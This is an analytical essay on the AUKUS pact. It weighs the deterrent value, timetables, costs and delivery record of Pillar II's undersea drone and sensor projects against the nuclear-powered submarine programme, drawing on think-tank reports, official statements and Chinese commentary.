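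Even for the submarines, the case for deterrence depends on Australia taking part. Kaushal told the House of Commons Defence Committee that senior State Department officials had hinted that the boats sold to Australia would be available in a Taiwan crisis, and that Australian politicians had vehemently denied it. Australia has also refused to put its submarines under American operational control in a crisis. According to Denmark and Edel, American policymakers have accepted this.

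Denmark and Edel think the worry may be overblown, because Australians and Americans have fought side by side in every major conflict since the First World War. They suggest that the two countries plan for contingencies together, with Australia keeping the final decision. That record is encouraging for Washington, but none of those wars was against a nuclear-armed country that was also Australia's largest trading partner.

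Pillar II depends less than the submarines do on whether Australia decides to join a war. If Australia stayed out, software already installed on American aircraft would keep working, although the Americans could lose new data from Australian buoys. China also can't be sure that Australia would stay out, and its planners would have to allow for even a moderate chance of facing Australian forces.

Britain's commitment is uncertain for a different reason. Kaushal warned that Russia's growing submarine fleet would increase the demand for British submarines in the Atlantic. According to a summary by Fred Thomas, an MP on the committee, the Pentagon told members that it wanted Britain to look after Europe and the High North.

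### How AUKUS looks from Beijing

China's foreign ministry has argued since 2021 that AUKUS is an exclusive bloc that fuels an arms race. Campbell answered that the countries raising alarm about AUKUS submarines have equal or better capabilities. Denmark and Edel present AUKUS as a response to a Chinese military build-up that they call unprecedented in modern history. These are reasonable answers to the question of who started the arms race, but they do not show that new allied weapons won't prompt China to build more.

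Tzinieris worries that China could mistake efforts to deter it for preparations to attack. For example, China keeps some of its nuclear missiles on submarines so that they would survive a first strike, and software that helps find attack submarines might also help find the ones carrying these missiles. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the submarines they rely on for retaliation were vulnerable, they might build more missiles or plan to use them earlier in a crisis.

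The signature project has a similar problem, because an outside observer may not be able to tell which payload an underwater vehicle is carrying. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) describes equipment that sounds defensive, but the Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* notes that the project also covers weapons. The Lowy Institute adds that maritime surveillance is not a "neutral public good", because governments decide which threats to look for and who sees the live data.

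Tzinieris suggests that the partners may make their security postures clearer. This would help prevent misunderstandings and strengthen deterrence, because a threat works best when the other side also believes it will be left alone if it holds back. That assurance is hard to convey without saying what the other side should hold back from.

### Evidence of an effect on China

There is little public evidence that Pillar II has changed Chinese calculations. Good evidence might be a PLA exercise redesigned around the new systems, a purchase meant to counter them, or a leaked assessment, but Tzinieris, Denmark and Edel cite nothing of this kind. Even two strong supporters seem to have thought in 2025 that Beijing was paying Pillar II too little attention, since they advised making the PLA more aware of it. When the three defence ministers said in 2023 that AUKUS was "already delivering" a deterrent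 effect, they were referring to the submarine plan, and they gave no evidence.

Some recent commentary on China Military Online, the PLA's English-language news site, also concentrates on submarines. *With US, UK deploying nuclear submarines to Australia* (2026) quotes the military expert Jin Yinan, who called the first American submarine deployment to Australia under AUKUS the first substantive progress since the pact began in 2021. His claim implies that five years of Pillar II trials did not count as substantive progress. *Is AUKUS a "scam" orchestrated by the US and the UK?* (2026), published eight days later, casts doubt on whether Australia will ever acquire its own submarines. Both articles are propaganda for foreign readers, and PLA planners may privately take Pillar II more seriously than Jin does.

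## Whether Pillar II matters more than the submarines

Several Western analysts hold nearly the opposite view to Jin's, that Pillar II matters at least as much as the submarines. They mean different things by this, and some of their reasons have held up better than others.

### What supporters claim

*AUKUS Is More Than Submarines*, a July 2023 article on the American national security website Just Security, makes the most modest claim, calling the second pillar "equally important". In *The AUKUS Alliance Has a Lot More to Offer Than Submarines*, Lauren Kahn wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that AUKUS's effect on innovation and technology sharing was "arguably more significant" than the submarines, which had taken nearly all the attention. The Strategist called Pillar II arguably of greater long-term value, and also harder to achieve. Tzinieris limits the comparison to deterrence,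 and thinks Pillar II could prove "more consequential" there. Neither Kahn nor The Strategist proposes giving up the submarines.

People who think Pillar II matters more than the submarines most often cite speed. The Strategist wrote in June 2023 that Pillar I was "some decades away" while Pillar II was "here and now". Kahn expected Pillar II to produce results continually while the submarines developed slowly. She quoted Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon industrial policy official, who said the submarines would come too late for a near-term conflict with China. He thought Pillar II might be ready in time, but only if Washington radically changed its export rules.

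Pillar II also has more uses than the submarines. In mid-2025, for example, the partners compared four Australian and four American optical atomic clocks at a naval laboratory in Washington, according to the Australian Department of Defence. Clocks this precise may one day help forces navigate when GPS fails, which would be as useful to an army or an air force as to a navy.

The cost argument is looser. Kahn calls AUKUS as a whole a cost-effective investment, partly because the United States gains expertise from its partners, but does not compare what each pillar would achieve for the same money.

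Just Security puts more weight on lasting cooperation. It describes Pillar II as "first and foremost a technology accelerator agreement" and says it should create long-term partnerships between governments, companies and civil society. Other friendly countries could join these partnerships more easily than work on nuclear propulsion.

One of these reasons can hold while another fails. If Pillar II fielded nothing before 2035, it could still build valuable habits of cooperation, but Greenwalt's argument would have failed completely. Having many uses can also slow a programme. Denmark and Edel blamed Pillar II's lack of results partly on its broad and growing scope.

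### Timetables and money

The speed argument looked stronger in 2023 than it does now, because the first major deliveries under both pillars are due in 2027.

| Item | Expected date | Money announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American and British submarines rotating through HMAS Stirling, near Perth | From 2027 | Up to US$5 billion from Australia for the base |
| Three to five American Virginia-class submarines for Australia | From the early 2030s | Part of an estimated A$268–368 billion by 2055 |
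| Submarines built in Australia | Early 2040s | Part of the same estimate |
| First Pillar II payloads for UUVs | From 2027 | More than £150 million from Britain |
| Ghost Shark UUVs for the Australian navy | Already in production | A$1.7 billion, from Australia's own investment programme |

"Some decades away" therefore fairly described only the submarines that Australia will build itself. *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* (Ceder, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Pentagon named the USS Colorado as the first boat in the rotational force, which will consist of four American submarines and one British. Marles expects the force to be in place from the end of 2027.

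ASPI's *Hedging our bets* (2026) notes that the rotational force is not a sovereign Australian capability. That matters a great deal if the aim is for Australia to defend itself, but less if the aim is to deter China soon, since the PLA would have to find the submarines whoever owned them. The United States would have these boats without AUKUS, so the gain comes from basing and repairing them closer to the South China Sea. In their CSIS report, Denmark and Edel cite an Australian estimate that Stirling will contribute 1,800 days of maintenance over five years. This is an average of 360 days a year, compared with the roughly 1,100 days of maintenance delays that a US Navy leader reported in 2022.

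The later submarine dates are less certain. Congress has bought two Virginia-class submarines a year since 2011, but American shipyards were building only about 1.13 a year in 2024. Of the US Navy's 48 attack submarines in the 2023 financial year, only 32 were ready for operations. ASPI lists three main risks to Australia's plan: the supply of Virginia-class boats, the life extension of its ageing Collins-class submarines, and the new design that Australia and Britain will build. If the submarines come late, anything useful that Pillar II has delivered by then will be more valuable.

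Pillar II is certainly cheaper than the submarines. John Blaxland and Kate Rosengreen, writing for ASPI in October 2026, spread the submarines' A$368 billion cost over 30 years and got A$12.3 billion a year, about a fifth of Australia's current defence spending. Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over a decade on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare, according to the Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). That averages at most A$580 million a year, about 5% of the submarine figure, and Australia would spend much of it even without AUKUS.

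But the smaller bill buys different equipment. Britain's £150 million is for payloads, which are useless without vehicles to carry them, and no vehicle in the table can do everything a crewed nuclear submarine can. The better argument from cost is that a navy can risk losing cheap equipment. *AUKUS Pillar II developments* (McHerron, 2026) reports that Australia is buying 40 Bluebottles, which are small uncrewed surface vessels, for A$176 million. That is A$4.4 million each, so a commander could send several into waters too dangerous for a crewed submarine.

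### The delivery record

The partners have held many trials. In late 2025, their main series, Maritime Big Play, brought more than 200 military personnel, scientists and company staff to Australia's east coast to test about 30 new capabilities, and engineers adapted the equipment on the spot. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations look ahead to 2026* (2026) promised further work on hunting submarines, maritime strike and seabed warfare. In the middle of the year, the three navies also practised protecting undersea infrastructure off Hawaii and in Lanternfish, a six-week exercise off Australia.

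However, few of these trials have led to equipment in service. Denmark and Edel wrote in August 2025 that the partners had "yet to produce a new trilateral capability" that would strengthen deterrence. The best counterexample is the P-8 software, but it had not yet reached Britain's aircraft, so their harsh judgement was fair.

Dean and Nason (2025), writing for the United States Studies Centre, blamed Pillar II's problems on money and organisation. Pillar II had no dedicated funding at any stage of development, and officials took three years to decide that the money would come from existing national programmes. Funding it this way also makes it hard for outsiders to work out what Pillar II costs. Australia had set up an agency with more than 550 employees for the submarines, but Pillar II had nothing comparable. Britain's defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar II team, losing much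 of the old team's knowledge of the programme and the companies involved.

Dean and Nason recalled that Pillar II was supposed to provide "quick wins" while the submarines took decades. They predicted that the submarine rotations of 2027 might instead be the first major result of AUKUS. If the payloads arrive early in 2027, Pillar II will have delivered first, but a lead of a few months would hardly support the original argument.

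The United States Studies Centre has also published a defence of Pillar II, *Patience please AUKUS Pillar 2 is indeed making progress*, which argues that critics have a skewed idea of success and that the programme is making substantial progress, including in laying the groundwork for later cooperation. The trade reforms are a good example of this groundwork. The argument is reasonable if Pillar II's value lies in lasting cooperation, but it does little to support the claim that Pillar II would be quick.

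Kahn's example of speed was Ghost Shark, a large underwater drone that Anduril developed with the Australian military. The two sides went from first conversation to signed contract in 161 days, and Anduril unveiled the prototype three months early. By October 2026 a factory in New South Wales was delivering Ghost Sharks to the navy at an increasing rate, according to Australia's defence industry minister, Pat Conroy. The drones will have reached the navy years before its first nuclear-powered submarine.

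Kahn gives AUKUS only part of the credit, though, and Australia is paying for the fleet from its own budget. Ghost Shark is strong evidence that a navy can get underwater drones much faster than submarines, but weaker evidence that three governments together can get them faster than one government working with one company.

### The signature project

The signature project addresses several of these criticisms because it has a defined product, a delivery date and some dedicated funding. In August 2025, Denmark and Edel called for visible projects and described the next six months as critical, but the governments took nine months to announce one.

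The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) describes a project with two phases. In the first, each country develops payloads for a different type of effect, and all three can fit them to their own vehicles. In the second, the partners design and produce payloads together. The project also covers "enabling systems", such as shared technical standards and common controls, which should let a British payload work on an Australian vehicle.

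Deliveries start in 2027, but the fact sheet gives no date for the second phase, so the first equipment to arrive will probably be national payloads that the other two countries can use. If those payloads are interchangeable, each navy would still benefit, because it would get three countries' payloads while paying to develop only some of them.

The planned uses are very broad for a single project. They include guarding cables and pipelines, surveillance, strike, resupply, finding submarines, attacking ships, clearing mines, electronic warfare and operations along a contested coast. The governments have settled on one type of vehicle without choosing a single military problem for it to solve, so the old complaint about a lack of focus still partly applies.

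Britain announced its share of the work on 27 October 2026. Felstead (2026), in *UK to lead sensor work for UUVs under AUKUS partnership*, lists three payloads:

- A synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many sonar pulses along the vehicle's path into one sharp image, as a much longer sonar would.
- A "Deployable Anti-Submarine Warfare Sensor", which the vehicle releases to detect and classify underwater threats.
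- A "Deployable Non-Kinetic Effector", meaning a device that acts on a target without striking it or blowing it up. The British defence ministry says only that it will "generate underwater effects".

Stephen Lovegrove, the British prime minister's representative on AUKUS, said the three undersea sensor payloads were among the most advanced that "any of our three nations have fielded", according to Naval Today. None will be available before 2027.

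The announcement followed the latest Maritime Big Play, which ran from 5 to 25 October out of San Diego. The partners tested crewed and uncrewed systems in anti-submarine warfare, "lethality", resupply under threat, and subsea and seabed warfare. Britain led the anti-submarine part and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets from six companies.

Australia used the exercise to reveal payloads for the underwater drones Ghost Shark and Speartooth, and for Bluebottle. The Australian ministers said such payloads can deliver, for example, supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones, and they took some of the new payloads to San Diego. A mine laid by an uncrewed vehicle in a strait or harbour approach is closer to deterrence by denial than anything on Britain's list, since an invasion fleet would have to clear it or risk hitting it. But the ministers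 said this work "complements" the signature project, so it may not be part of it.

A few weeks earlier, on 13 September, the British and American navies launched an unarmed Mk 48 torpedo from Excalibur, Britain's experimental underwater drone, at a test range in Scotland. They wanted to prove that the weapon and the vehicle could work together mechanically, electrically and through their software. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, notes that the US Navy had approved the effort only seven months earlier, in February.

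That is impressively fast, but it also means the work began three months before the ministers announced the signature project that now gets some of the credit. Rafidiarimanda, who writes a newsletter on AUKUS, still regards Pillar II as an experiment "waiting for investment and deployment at scale". Britain has a particular problem with scale because Excalibur, its first vehicle of this size, is only a test vehicle.

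Edel wrote that September that AUKUS as a whole still had to prove its scaffolding could "bear weight". In his brief for ASPI, Barros measures success by how long forces wait for equipment that meets an agreed need. The 30 capabilities tested in late 2025 would not count by this measure until forces received some of them.

The result would depend heavily on the start date. The first payloads would arrive seven to 19 months after the May 2026 announcement, which is excellent for military equipment, but more than five years after the leaders named undersea capabilities as a priority in September 2021. Barros's method would settle this only if the governments recorded when they agreed on a need and what the equipment had to do. So far they have publicly promised a date and a range of uses, but no standard of performance.

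### Submarines as the centrepiece

Blaxland and Rosengreen reject the idea that newer technology could replace the submarines. They want Australia to judge AUKUS by the whole undersea capability it builds, but they still call nuclear-powered submarines the "operational centrepiece".

The main argument for the submarines concerns distance. Australia's present submarines run on batteries underwater and must regularly raise a mast to take in air for the diesel engines that recharge them. They have to do this a dozen or more times between Perth and Darwin, and Chinese satellites and drones, helped by AI that spots anomalies, are increasingly able to detect it. A nuclear-powered submarine can stay submerged for the whole journey. Pillar II's payloads do not solve this problem, although long-range drones could do some of the same jobs without risking a crew.

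Blaxland and Rosengreen also dispute the claim that new sensors will soon make the oceans transparent and submarines obsolete. They argue that the sea is vast and noisy, and that submarines have become quieter as sensors have improved. A large sensor network needs cables, buoys and satellites, which an enemy would attack early in a war. They add that China is still building nuclear-powered submarines.

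This argument is convincing for the next decade or so, but an ocean that stays opaque will also make Chinese submarines hard to find with Pillar II's own sensors. If sensors improve dramatically, Australia's submarines will be in more danger, and the partners may not be the first to benefit because China has a large research lead in underwater drones and sonar.

The three governments present the pillars as complementary. Their fact sheet describes uncrewed systems as a "force multiplier for crewed platforms", and the UK Government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* says the new technology will reinforce the future submarine fleet. A drone launched from a torpedo tube needs a submarine to carry it, though Ghost Sharks and Bluebottles can operate without one.

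The submarines may also depend on Pillar II politically. Just Security argued in 2023 that rapid progress on advanced technology would help maintain public consent for defence spending during the decades it takes to build the submarines. Barros argues that if Pillar II keeps producing activity but no equipment, the governments will find it harder to sustain confidence in AUKUS while the main results of Pillar I are still years away.
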